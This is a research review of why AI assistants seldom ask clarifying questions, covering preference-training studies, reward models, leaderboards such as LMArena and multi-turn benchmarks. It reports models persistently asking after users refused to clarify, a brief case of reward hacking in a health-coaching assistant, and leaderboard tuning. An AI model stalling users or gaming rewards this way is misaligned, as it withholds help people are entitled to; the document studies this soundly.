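AI assistants also gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. Users corrected misunderstandings in 18% of turns with AI and 3% in MultiWOZ. The tasks differ between the datasets, so the type of assistant may not fully explain these differences.

People are not always a good standard for when to ask. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) analysed a building task in which human builders rarely questioned ambiguous references. One builder, told to do "the same thing" elsewhere, went ahead without asking and then found that much of the work had to be mirrored. Language models placed in these conversations sometimes asked straight away.

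Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues also built a benchmark, RIFTS, from 1,740 real opening messages. A model trained on the logs predicted from each message whether the user would later have to correct, clarify or build on the reply. Existing assistants asked a suitable question on only 2% of the messages that needed one. With this model's predictions of which requests needed a question, Llama 3.1 8B scored 54% overall, against an average of 23% for the unaided assistants. The labels are imperfect, since one message labelled as needing clarification is a request for a football match prediction, where a question would hardly help.

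### Not noticing or not asking?

Su and Cardie's figures allow a rough estimate of how the failures divide. Suppose a model truly recognises a share *d* of the ambiguous questions, and calls the rest ambiguous as often as it does clear ones. If *h* is the rate at which it flags ambiguous questions and *f* the rate for clear ones, then

$$h=d+(1-d)f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d=\frac{h-f}{1-f}.$$

This gives about 49% for GPT-4.1, 48% for GPT-4o, 35% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10% for GPT-4 and 5% for Qwen2.5-14B. Since these models almost never asked for clarification, the best two could recognise the ambiguity in roughly half of their failures but didn't ask about it. They couldn't recognise it in the other half, and the weakest couldn't in nearly all of theirs. The true shares could be higher if AmbigQA's annotators overlooked some readings, or lower if models notice less ambiguity when nobody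 has told them to look for it.

When assistants recognise an ambiguity but don't ask about it, their behaviour is consistent with the claim that preference training makes them poor at clarification. Su and Cardie blame training that rewards answers annotators rate as helpful. But they tested only finished assistants, so their results can't show whether the cause is preference training, fine-tuning on examples in which the assistant always answers, or a prompt that requires an answer.

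When an assistant doesn't recognise that a request is ambiguous, preference training is harder to blame. If a model never learned about the 1967 film, rewarding it for asking clarifying questions would not teach it about the film. Preference training could still contribute if raters overlook a request's second meaning and so teach the model to overlook it too.

Models clearly keep the ability to ask questions after training, since GPT-4o went from asking in 2.5% of cases to 99% when the task changed. Whatever discourages questions in ordinary chat has set a default that prompts can change. Simply telling a model to ask more may therefore make it ask too often instead of answering too early. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5 already tend to ask too often when they are given the option.

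## Does preference training itself make models ask less?

Several papers blame preference training without comparing the same model before and after it. Herlihy and colleagues, for example, measured how GPT-4 handles underspecified requests and only conjectured that single-turn annotation was the cause.

### GPT-4's default response

Herlihy and colleagues took 600 English requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and had a language model judge how much each one left out. It rated 142, or 24%, as missing something essential to a good answer. One user wrote only that a friend barely talked to them any more and that they didn't know why. The researchers also built artificial requests for films, gifts and plants, in which a simulated user had up to four requirements and mentioned only some of them. GPT-4 hedged or asked for clarification more often as more information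 was missing. But it usually answered directly even when something essential was missing.

The researchers then let the film conversations run for a second turn. Another model played the user and revealed a requirement if GPT-4 asked about it. Conversations that opened with a question produced no recommendation in the first turn, but the films recommended in the second met more of the user's requirements than those in direct answers, especially when the original request mentioned at most one requirement.

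GPT-4's behaviour depended heavily on the prompt. When told to ask if important factors were missing and otherwise to answer, it asked mainly about the vaguest requests, though often with more than three questions at once. Telling it only to consider whether it had enough information changed little. A system that found the five most similar past requests and used the strategy that had worked best for them did slightly better than prompting. The simulated user answered every question truthfully and never lost patience, which favours asking.

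These experiments compare ways of steering one finished model. GPT-4's default behavior served the simulated users badly, but the experiments didn't include a version of GPT-4 without preference training, so nobody can tell from the results where that behavior came from. Herlihy and colleagues call the link to annotation a conjecture in their abstract, but in their conclusion they say they "explain how this issue stems from the annotation process".

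### Models and people at the same point in a conversation

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh and colleagues, 2023) tracks a model's questions, checkpoint by checkpoint, through both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. It still seems to be the only study that does this, though its models are now old and small.

The study uses conversations between two people, one of whom acts as the expert. Crowdworkers gave emotional support, teachers gave English lessons in a chatroom, and persuaders asked a partner to donate to charity. The researchers sampled 100 conversations of each kind. For each message the expert had written, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point and a short instruction, such as to play a therapist, and had it write the next message. Each generated message therefore had a human counterpart with the same history. GPT-4 then labelled each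 message with at most one grounding act.

The table shows the percentage of messages that contained each act, with the human experts first and GPT-3.5 second.

| Grounding act | Emotional support | English lessons | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.9 / 10.8 | 12.0 / 11.6 | 8.2 / 1.7 |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9 / 1.1 | 16.6 / 5.7 | 6.1 / 1.8 |
| Clarification | 3.1 / 0.0 | 3.8 / 0.6 | 0.3 / 0.0 |

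Shaikh and colleagues report that GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain grounding acts, though a simple average of the nine declines in the table is about 73%. The gap varies widely. In English lessons, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions almost as often as the teachers did, and in persuasion even the people hardly ever asked clarifying questions.

Little of the gap concerns ambiguous requests. The researchers read 160 cases in which a human supporter had used a grounding act and the model had not, and could classify 132. In 44% of those, the supporter acknowledged something to show empathy, and in another 39% the supporter asked a follow-up question. Only about ten cases involved a question that resolved a specific ambiguity. The supporters were also counselling, teaching or persuading, and counsellors and teachers have reasons to ask questions that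 someone answering a recipe request does not.

### One model at successive stages of training

To look for a cause, Shaikh and colleagues trained the open model Mistral 7B with a public recipe. They first fine-tuned it on example conversations from the UltraChat dataset, saving ten checkpoints. They then trained the checkpoint that agreed best with people using DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preference pairs, and saved ten more. They replayed the emotional-support conversations with each checkpoint.

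Their main measure was whether the model used grounding acts at the same points as the human supporter. They calculated this with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of messages on which the person and the model match, because both used the act or neither did. *p*ₑ is the share that would match if each used the act at its usual rate but at random points. The paper multiplies kappa by 100, so perfect agreement scores 100. A model that asks for clarification at random points scores about 0, even if it does so exactly as often as people do.

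Agreement did not correlate with the amount of supervised fine-tuning, but it fell as DPO went on, with correlations of −0.70 for follow-ups, −0.89 for acknowledgements and −0.78 for clarifications. These correlations measure how steadily agreement fell, not by how much. They also come from a single training run, and some drop was likely because DPO started from the best of ten noisy checkpoints. However, that choice would better explain an immediate drop than a decline that continued across later checkpoints.

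Shaikh and colleagues also tested the Archangel models, versions of Llama 7B that other researchers had trained with either DPO or PPO on human feedback, including Anthropic's comparisons and votes on Reddit. The next table shows the results for questions in the emotional-support conversations. The "all questions" column is the sum of the two rates before it.

| Model | Follow-ups | Clarifications | All questions | κ, follow-ups | κ, clarifications |
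|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 27.9% | 3.1% | 30.9% | – | – |
| Mistral, fine-tuned | 20.0% | 0.5% | 20.5% | 18.5 | 12.4 |
| Mistral, then DPO | 16.0% | 0.9% | 16.9% | 15.3 | 9.8 |
| Llama, pretrained only | 15.6% | 3.0% | 18.6% | 18.2 | 14.5 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 15.2% | 2.2% | 17.5% | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Llama, then DPO | 11.2% | 2.1% | 13.3% | 12.1 | 5.2 |
| Llama, then PPO | 12.1% | 2.6% | 14.7% | 13.2 | 6.5 |

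### Fewer questions, but not fewer clarifications

Clarifications became more common after preference training in two of the three comparisons. In Mistral they rose from 0.47% to 0.93% of messages, but the margins of error (0.5 and 0.8 points) are about as large as the rates. In Llama they rose from 2.24% to 2.58% after PPO and fell slightly after DPO. The paper reports that grounding acts became 7% rarer on average after PPO, but that average combines a 20% fall in follow-ups, a 16% fall in acknowledgements and a 15% rise in clarifications.

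The agreement scores for clarifications rest on very few cases. Each Mistral version wrote at most about 1,100 messages in this test, so the fine-tuned one clarified about five times and the DPO one about ten. Judging from the kappa scores, about two of each version's clarifications came where the human supporter had also clarified. The DPO version scored lower because it clarified a few more times where the supporter had not, which is hardly evidence that DPO taught it to guess. The human benchmark is also shaky, since pairs of counsellors who continued the same 50 conversations had an agreement score of 48 on clarifications, based on only four cases.

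Follow-ups are common enough to give a firmer result. They fell in all three comparisons, and so did agreement with people about where to ask them. Preference training reduced the total number of both kinds of question by 17% in Mistral, 24% in Llama with DPO and 16% in Llama with PPO. This total is a better guide to clarifying questions than the count of clarifications alone, because Shaikh and colleagues used the simple "O.K." test, which counts many clarifying questions as follow-ups. But in an emotional-support chat, many follow-ups just keep the conversation going, and an assistant that dropped those would not necessarily guess more when a request is ambiguous.

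DPO also made Mistral use acknowledgements more often. They rose from 12% of messages to 19%, while the rate for people was 13%. As a result, the three grounding acts together rose from 33% of Mistral's messages to 36%, even though questions became rarer. In the 2025 study of real chat logs, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues likewise found that assistants overuse acknowledgements, and warned that this gives users a false sense of being understood.

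OpenAI's models differed in a similar way. An instruction-following version of GPT-3.5, trained by an older procedure, asked follow-up questions in 29% of messages, about as often as people. The chat version did so in 11% and GPT-4 in 12%. The older model, like the other two, almost never asked clarifying questions. OpenAI hasn't published how the training differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training.

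Shaikh and colleagues also tried prompting GPT-3.5 to clarify, follow up and acknowledge without overdoing it. Follow-ups rose from 11% to 42% of messages, well above the human rate. They describe the improvement in agreement as minimal, but kappa for follow-ups more than doubled, from 12.5 to 26.4, the highest of any model they tested. Clarifications rose from zero to 1.2% of messages, and their kappa fell to −1.7, about what it would be if none of them coincided with a human clarification. With only about a dozen clarifications, chance would produce less than one match on average, so the negative score is little evidence of whether the questions were sensible.

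### Do the preference labels count against questions?

If preference training teaches models to ask less, the labels should tend to favour replies without questions. They do in UltraFeedback, where Shaikh and colleagues found a question in 13.77% of preferred replies and 18.35% of rejected ones. That count includes all questions, even a polite "Does that help?" after a full answer, and it doesn't account for other differences between the replies. UltraFeedback's labels also come from a language model, so the count isn't direct evidence of what human raters prefer.

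Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for such preferences in seven feedback datasets without deciding in advance what to search for. They converted each reply into a list of numbers and trained a small network, a sparse autoencoder, to describe the difference between the two replies in each pair using a few recurring features. A language model then described each feature in words. The researchers estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

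In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, giving direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions was a feature in 24% of pairs. Replies with this feature were more likely to win by 7 percentage points, roughly 53.5% compared with 46.5%. Users of LMArena, a site where people vote between chatbots, had a much stronger preference against refusals, which lowered a reply's chance of winning by 31 points. The 7-point difference is only a correlation, since the direct replies may have been better in other ways. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn such a pattern whether or not it caused the raters' choices.

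This evidence is more relevant than the UltraFeedback count because the labels come from people and the Archangel models learned partly from the same data. Anthropic's raters also preferred direct advice even though they expected another turn.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded raters' eye movements, includes an extreme example of this. A user wanted interesting flavourings for beef patties. The rejected reply tentatively suggested that they might be looking for something like a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The preferred reply said that humans have put mayonnaise and mustard in beef patties, then discussed mayonnaise as a weapon. The rejected reply was plainly more useful, but this is only one pair, and raters can be careless.

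People who go through a whole exchange may judge questions differently. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment on everyday decisions, participants rated an exchange that included the eventual answer. Those whose assistant asked clarifying questions felt better understood and were more satisfied than those whose assistant asked none.

### What reward models learn from divided raters

A reward model can distort the raters' views. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied pairs of replies on which raters disagreed. In MultiPref, a dataset with four raters per pair, raters disagreed on 39% of pairs, not counting cases of only slight preference. A hand-checked sample suggests that underspecified requests contributed to about a fifth of these disagreements. For example, an instruction to pretend to be a database server can reasonably be read in different ways. One model described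 itself as a server, while another displayed a command prompt and asked what to do next.

Standard reward models scored one reply clearly higher than the other on these divided pairs, much as they did when raters agreed. The size of the gap predicted which pairs had split the raters no better than chance. If most raters wanted one reading of a request and a minority wanted another, training would therefore push the assistant firmly towards the majority's reading, with no signal that the request was ambiguous. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did better with a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number.

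Some developers remove response pairs that raters disagree on before training. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the NVIDIA dataset, Wang and colleagues discarded comparisons on which even the three closest ratings were far apart, because they took this as a sign that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something. This makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also discards some requests that raters interpreted differently, where a clarifying question would have been most useful.

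AI judges may also give clarifying questions lower scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had an AI judge score replies to underspecified requests out of ten. Replies that asked for clarification averaged 6.94, while replies that covered several possible answers averaged 8.48. That preference may be reasonable, since covering two short answers can be better than asking. The test also didn't compare asking a question with making a single confident guess, which is the comparison that matters most here.

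Preference rewards may sometimes encourage questions too. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists faults in a health-coaching assistant's replies, including asking two or more questions in a single turn, which makes the reply read like a checklist. If preference training caused that habit, whether it makes models ask more or fewer questions depends on what raters in a particular setting like.

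### Labels, algorithms and example answers

DPO can also make a model ask more. *It Depends* (2025), a study of ambiguous references, describes a model trained with DPO on nearly 1,400 examples, some with a clarification as the preferred reply. On one of the study's test sets, the trained model clarified and hedged more often in all five languages tested, while the number of correct replies stayed about the same. This was still single-turn preference training, because the labels compared one reply with another.

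So judging one reply at a time doesn't force a model to ask less. A more defensible claim is that raters who see only one reply tend to favour answers over clarifying questions. To test this, researchers would need to keep the requests, raters and algorithm the same and change only how much of the conversation the raters judge. None of these experiments does that, though a later comparison of reward types for CollabLLM, a method that trains on simulated conversations, comes closer.

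Supervised fine-tuning may also partly explain why models ask so few questions. Only 11.83% of the UltraChat conversations used for Mistral contained any question from the assistant. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) shows how strongly fine-tuning examples can affect this behavior. The original Llama and Qwen assistants answered nearly every ambiguous message directly. After further supervised fine-tuning on conversations with clarifying questions, they chose the right action on 68% and 71% of ambiguous messages, respectively, and their accuracy on clear ones fell by only one or two points. They improved much less at giving the right answer afterwards.

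In the Archangel models, supervised fine-tuning and DPO both seem to have made the model ask less. The pretrained Llama clarified in 3.0% of messages, almost exactly the human rate. Supervised fine-tuning reduced that to 2.2%, and DPO reduced it by only another 0.1 points. Follow-ups instead fell mostly during DPO, by 4.0 points, compared with 0.4 during supervised fine-tuning.

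## Do benchmarks and leaderboards reward answering at once?

Developers judge single replies both when they train models and when they compare finished ones. Public benchmarks and leaderboards help them decide which version to release, and they advertise it with the scores. If these tests give a clarifying question less credit than a guess, developers have a reason to prefer assistants that answer at once, even if the preference labels used in training favor neither.

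### What a clarifying question scores

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe the most common benchmarks as fixed sets of questions with predefined answers or test cases, such as the multiple-choice test MMLU and the programming test HumanEval. A clarifying question matches no answer and passes no test case, so it scores zero. That is the right score when the task includes all the information needed. When information is missing, though, a lucky guess earns full credit. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, make this objection to current benchmarks for coding agents, which they say reward only correct execution.

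If a test contains only complete tasks, the assistant never needs to ask for missing information, so the test never penalises a useful question. It can discourage useful questions only if the habit of answering at once carries over to incomplete requests. Some carry-over is plausible, but models can also distinguish between settings, as GPT-4o did with trivia and company accounts.

Other benchmarks use a judge model instead of an answer key. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard use fixed sets of open-ended prompts, and a language model compares each reply with another model's reply to the same prompt. A clarifying question can win under this format, but the judge, like a rater of single replies, has no access to the conversation that would have followed. The judge model that Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested preferred replies covering several answers.

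MT-Bench adds a second turn. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes it as 80 hand-written multi-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. The second user message is written in advance, so it cannot answer the assistant's questions. If the first message requests an article about a holiday and the second requests a shorter version, an assistant that responds to the first by asking where the user went gets no answer and has no article to shorten. MT-Bench probably has little influence on leading developers now, since their models already had near-perfect scores by early 2025.

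### Voting on LMArena

On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, receives replies from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, the same formula that reward models use. In one respect, this set-up is more favorable to clarifying questions than having hired raters rank replies, because the voter wrote the prompt, knows what it meant, and can answer a question before voting.

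Few voters continue the conversation. By January 2024, conversations on the site averaged 1.3 turns, according to Chiang and colleagues, compared with 2.3 in Anthropic's preference data. About 86% of the 1,260,967 votes analysed in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) came after a single turn. Those votes were cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions did not change. The share may be lower today because longer conversations have become more common on the site.

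With 86% of conversations ending after one turn, assistants that ask questions would do badly unless voters liked the questions themselves. Suppose, ignoring ties, that an assistant's question won every vote in the 14% of conversations that continued. It would still have to win 42% of the votes cast right after the question to break even overall. The required share is probably lower in practice, because visitors who receive a question have more reason than most to write again.

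Continuing the conversation doesn't fully solve the problem, because each message goes to both models. If one model asks which kind of football the user means and the other names Ronaldo, the user's reply, "American football", also reaches the model that guessed, which can then correct itself. Both models may end with the right answer, but only the one that guessed gave an answer in the first turn.

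It is hard to tell how voters treat clarifying questions. The log that Chen and colleagues used records the length of each reply and flags refusals, but it contains no text, so researchers cannot use it to identify questions. The closest evidence comes from Movva and colleagues, who found that voters on the site strongly disliked refusals. Clarifying questions are different from refusals, although both leave the voter without an immediate answer.

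### Multi-turn tests whose turns stand alone

A test can contain many turns and still demand little conversational skill. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) calls a test episodic if each turn adds a subtask that can be scored separately. For example, a user might ask for a summary of an article, then a translation of the summary, then a title. The later requests refer to earlier text, but each one is fully specified when the user makes it.

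In a cumulative test, the assistant has to combine information from several turns to do one task. A user might ask for a dinner menu, then mention that there will be eight guests, that one is vegetarian and that the oven is broken. The final menu has to satisfy every condition, so the assistant may have to drop a roast it suggested in the first turn. In an episodic test, the assistant has no chance to make that early mistake, so a high score is little evidence that it would recover from one.

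Episodic tests also make it hard to measure how much worse models do over multiple turns. Their tasks usually differ from those in single-turn tests, so a difference in scores could come from either the tasks or the number of turns. Laban and Hayashi therefore gave models the same tasks in one message and in pieces over several turns, and average scores fell from about 90% with one message to 65% with several. They conclude that episodic tests overestimate how well models handle conversation.

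### Do developers tune to these scores?

The claim that benchmarks discourage clarifying questions is true only if scoring rules favour answers, developers adjust their models to raise the scores, and those adjustments make the models ask less.

The best evidence for the first of these comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). They collected battles from LMArena between January and March 2025 and traced 27 unnamed models to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Developers could withdraw a version without publishing its score, which let them pick the version that voters liked best. Picking this way also inflates ratings through luck, because if several versions are equally good, the highest measured rating will on average be above their true level.

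Singh and colleagues tried this themselves. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069. The difference was within the margin of error, but four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both finalists on the company's internal tests, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

They also tested whether training on arena data raises scores. They fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of training examples that came from arena data (0%, 30% or 70%). A judge model compared each copy's replies to ArenaHard prompts with those of Llama 3.1 8B, and they separately tested the copies on MMLU.

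| Share of arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on arena data more than doubled the win rate without improving general knowledge. So a developer could tune a model to the arena, and the largest developers have the data to do it. OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the data the site collected. But Singh and colleagues only infer that developers train on this data, which they call likely given what is at stake. They also show that companies with more models and more battles on the site tend to have higher ratings. This correlation may arise because companies with more money can afford both more entries and better models. The paper discloses that many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

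None of these experiments counted clarifying questions. Voters' preferences for format, tone or thoroughness could explain the whole gain on ArenaHard, with no change in how the model handles an ambiguous request. The claim that pursuing higher ratings leads models to ask fewer clarifying questions is still an inference from how people vote.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) uses the same audit to argue more broadly that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive replies are to typical users with typical queries, not how well models do sustained work. But the audit is mostly about which models the site tests, how often, and who sees the data. The large share of votes cast after one turn supports the argument better.

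Arena ratings are also only one influence on what developers release. Singh and colleagues say developers choose a final version by compromising across many tests, though they think a clear lead on a leaderboard can be the deciding factor. Customers also run private tests. In OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*, the trading firm Jane Street reports results on its internal coding benchmarks, and the legal AI company Harvey praises the model for pointing out unsupported assumptions. OpenAI chose which testimonials to print, but they suggest that some paying customers value having assumptions questioned, which scoring against an answer key doesn't measure.

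Live user feedback only partly corrects for this. Like a single-turn preference label, a thumbs-up on a single reply doesn't measure how that reply affects the rest of the conversation. Ratings can also fall when the model hasn't changed. Chen and colleagues found that for the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, apparently because voters became harder to please. A developer who blamed the model for such a fall might change behaviour that was working well.

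### Tests that score conversation

Newer benchmarks are designed to reward abilities that older ones miss. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, uses 273 prewritten conversations averaging five turns, and the model writes only the final reply. In one conversation, a user looking for a restaurant mentions that their girlfriend has a nut allergy, and later asks for dessert recipes to make for her, so the model should suggest recipes without nuts. Other conversations test whether a model still follows an instruction from the first message, returns to the right earlier version of a document, or stays consistent with its own statements when the user contradicts them.

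For each conversation, a person wrote a yes-or-no question about the final reply, and a judge model answered it. Judge models given these questions agreed with experienced human raters 93% of the time, compared with 36% when they assessed the whole conversation without them.

MultiChallenge conversations build on earlier turns, but the benchmark tests memory and consistency more than clarification. In the dessert example, the judge checks whether any suggested recipe contains nuts. A reply that asked about allergies would contain no recipes, and so no nuts, but it would show that the model had failed to use what the user had already said. The conversation usually contains everything the model needs, so a high score doesn't show that the model would ask for missing information.

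The best model at launch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 41.4%. Scores were bound to be low because the researchers kept only conversations on which at least three of six leading models had failed. Scale has since changed the judge and revised 54 of the tasks. In March 2026, Gupta and Siegel (2026) reported a top score of 65.7% in *MultiChallenge Update* and asked whether about 66% might be a soft ceiling for current methods. Models have since passed that level, with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 82.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 78.7% on the Scale Labs leaderboard. The hardest category in March was returning to earlier versions of a document, on which models averaged about 38.5%.

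*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) directly scores a model's decision to ask or answer. It starts from 1,020 ambiguous requests, each paired with a clarifying question. A language model then continues each conversation as six types of user, whose replies are precise, vague, wrong, contradictory, off the point, or a refusal to clarify. At each turn, the tested model must choose between asking and answering. Answering counts as correct after a precise reply or a refusal, and asking counts as correct after the other four kinds. The table shows how often six of the ten models made the correct choice after the user's first reply.

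| Model | Asks again after a vague reply | Answers after a precise reply | Answers after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9% | 69.2% | 40.7% |
| o3 | 73.3% | 55.9% | 56.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.8% | 36.8% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.5% | 48.7% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.1% | 70.4% | 39.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.5% | 96.6% | 72.9% |

Only the small Qwen model clearly asks too little in these results, although Luo and colleagues conclude that models consistently do. Averaged over the six user types, eight of the ten models were wrong more often when they should have answered than when they should have asked. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept asking 85% of users who had just refused to clarify. Some of this apparent over-asking may be reasonable, since one precise reply doesn't always supply everything a task needs.

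The paper also reports that accuracy falls as conversations get longer, but the fall seems to come largely from the scoring. A model apparently gets credit at turn two only if it was also right at turn one. Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly in 53.4% of first turns and 71.2% of second turns, and multiplying the two gives 38.0%, exactly its reported score at turn two. The same calculation comes within a point of the reported score for all ten models. The falling score therefore doesn't show that models make worse decisions later in a conversation.

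In ClarifyMT-Bench, every model asked for clarification on more than half of the ambiguous requests, even in the first turn, whereas assistants rarely do so in real chat logs. Unlike an ordinary chat, the benchmark tells the model to choose between asking and answering, so it is a better measure of a model's judgement about when to ask than of its default behaviour.

HiL-Bench, also from Scale, tests whether agents notice when a task is missing information and ask for it. Muse Wonder 1.0 has the top score on the Scale Labs leaderboard at 79.7, and GPT-6 Astra scores 65.3.

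Developers sometimes report scores on conversation tests when they release a model. LLM Stats' *Scale MultiChallenge* page lists six developer-reported scores, including 69.6% for GPT-5. Scale Labs' own *MultiChallenge* leaderboard gives GPT-5 63.2% with reasoning switched on. More dramatic scores can draw attention away from these. When The Next Web (2026) covered the launch of GPT-6 Astra, it highlighted figures for abstract reasoning, mathematics, command-line tasks and scientific workflows.

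## How much worse do assistants do when instructions arrive over several turns?

People often start with a rough request and add the details later. The multi-turn gap is the difference between an assistant's score when it gets all the information in one message and its score when it gets the same information over several. Laban and Hayashi measured this gap in May 2025 with a test that other groups have since adapted.

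### A maths problem in five pieces

One of their problems comes from GSM8K, a collection of school maths exercises. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour for a fight with his sister, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. How long does he need to get to 60? He loses 8 an hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

In a sharded conversation, the user reveals a complete instruction one piece, or shard, at a time. Slightly reworded, the shards of the snowball problem are:

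1. How long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. His opponent is his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60 altogether.
5. Two of them melt every 15 minutes.

A model that answers after the fourth shard will probably say three hours. That answer is premature because it assumes that nothing melts. When the fifth shard arrives, the model has to abandon that answer and redo the sum.

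Laban and Hayashi took 90 to 120 instructions from existing benchmarks for each of six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving school maths problems, captioning tables and summarising about twenty documents. They used GPT-4o to draft the shards, then reviewed and edited every set by hand. The first shard always states the overall goal, and the others make sense in any order.

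### Three ways of giving the same instruction

Each model received every instruction in three forms:

- FULL is the original instruction in one message.
- CONCAT is a single message that lists all the shards as bullet points.
- SHARDED reveals at most one shard per turn.

FULL and SHARDED differ in wording as well as timing, so a gap between their scores could mean that some information was lost when the researchers split up the instruction. CONCAT tests for this because it has the wording of SHARDED and the timing of FULL. If rewording were the problem, CONCAT scores would fall too, but they averaged 95.1% of FULL scores. Some of this agreement comes from how the researchers selected instructions, since they kept only those whose CONCAT version reached at least 80% of the FULL score in trial runs. But the SHARDED conversations use the same instructions, so the comparison is still fair.

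In most of the SHARDED conversations, GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It is given all the shards and the conversation so far, picks the shard that fits best and rephrases it. If the assistant asks how fast Jay works, for example, GPT-4o-mini can reveal the third shard. The assistant isn't told that more information is coming. GPT-4o-mini also sorts each of the assistant's replies into one of seven types, such as a clarifying question, a refusal or an attempt at a full answer. If the reply is an attempt, the program extracts the answer and scores it. The conversation ends when an attempt is correct or the user has no shards left, and its score is that of the best attempt.

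The researchers checked a sample of conversations by hand and found that simulator errors had spoiled about 2% of them, far too few to explain the results.

### A loss of 39%

Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the strongest available at the time. They ran each instruction ten times in each form, producing more than 200,000 conversations. The table gives scores out of 100, averaged over the models.

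| Task | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Database queries | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Calls to software tools | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| School maths | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Table captions | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Document summaries | 22 | 21 | 14 |

Every model did worse on every task when the instruction arrived in pieces. Rewording the instruction explains almost none of the loss in maths or tool calls, though it may account for around 6 of the 21 points lost in Python. Stronger models lost almost as much as weaker ones, with Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all losing between 35% and 39% of their FULL scores.

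The average relative loss over all models and tasks was 39%. The researchers divided each SHARDED score by the matching FULL score and averaged the results. The fall from 90% to 65% mentioned earlier, from the paper's introduction, is an absolute loss of 25 points, or a relative loss of 28%. Those percentages are hard to match to the detailed results, where the six tasks average about 66 for FULL and 39 for SHARDED. The drop of 26 points is close, but the starting level is much lower than 90. The May 2025 version also gives 35% in the caption of its first figure. The final version, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, has 39% there, so the 35% was probably left over from an earlier draft.

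Splitting a task over several turns does not always lower scores. In another test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a ten-sentence German document that arrived two sentences at a time. They scored no lower than when they received the whole document at once. Translation is close to an episodic task, in which each turn can be handled on its own, because new sentences rarely change how earlier ones should be translated.

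### Aptitude and unreliability

A model's average can fall because its best work gets worse or because it does its best work less often. To tell these apart, Laban and Hayashi look at the spread of scores *S* over repeated runs of the same instruction. Aptitude is the 90th percentile, a score that only the top tenth of runs exceed. Unreliability is the distance from there down to the 10th percentile:

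$$A = P_{90}(S), \qquad U = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S).$$

Suppose a model writes the same summary ten times from a single message and scores 80, 80, 85, 85, 90, 90, 90, 90, 95 and 95. Its average is 88, its aptitude is 95 and its unreliability is 95 − 80 = 15. When the instruction arrives in pieces, it scores 20, 20, 40, 50, 60, 70, 70, 80, 90 and 90. Its aptitude falls only to 90, which means it can still write a good summary. But its average falls to 59 and its unreliability rises to 90 − 20 = 70, so the user can no longer count on getting one.

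The real results follow this pattern less sharply. From FULL to SHARDED, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. The 90th percentile score fell from about 76 to 65, and the 10th percentile score from about 53 to 15. When the whole instruction came in one message, stronger models were also much more reliable. GPT-4.1 had an unreliability of 14, compared with 49 for Llama 3.1 8B. In sharded conversations the figures were 47 and 56, so most of GPT-4.1's advantage disappeared.

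On four of the six tasks an answer is either right or wrong, so each run scores 100 or 0. Laban and Hayashi illustrate the measures on such tasks with two models that each average 60% over ten instructions. The first solves six of the instructions every time and the other four never, so its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. The second solves nine of them in six or seven runs out of ten and the last one never, so both figures are 90. Asking again is worthwhile only with the second model. Unreliability is a coarse measure on these tasks, though, because an instruction that a model solves in two runs out of ten gets the same maximum value as one it solves in eight.

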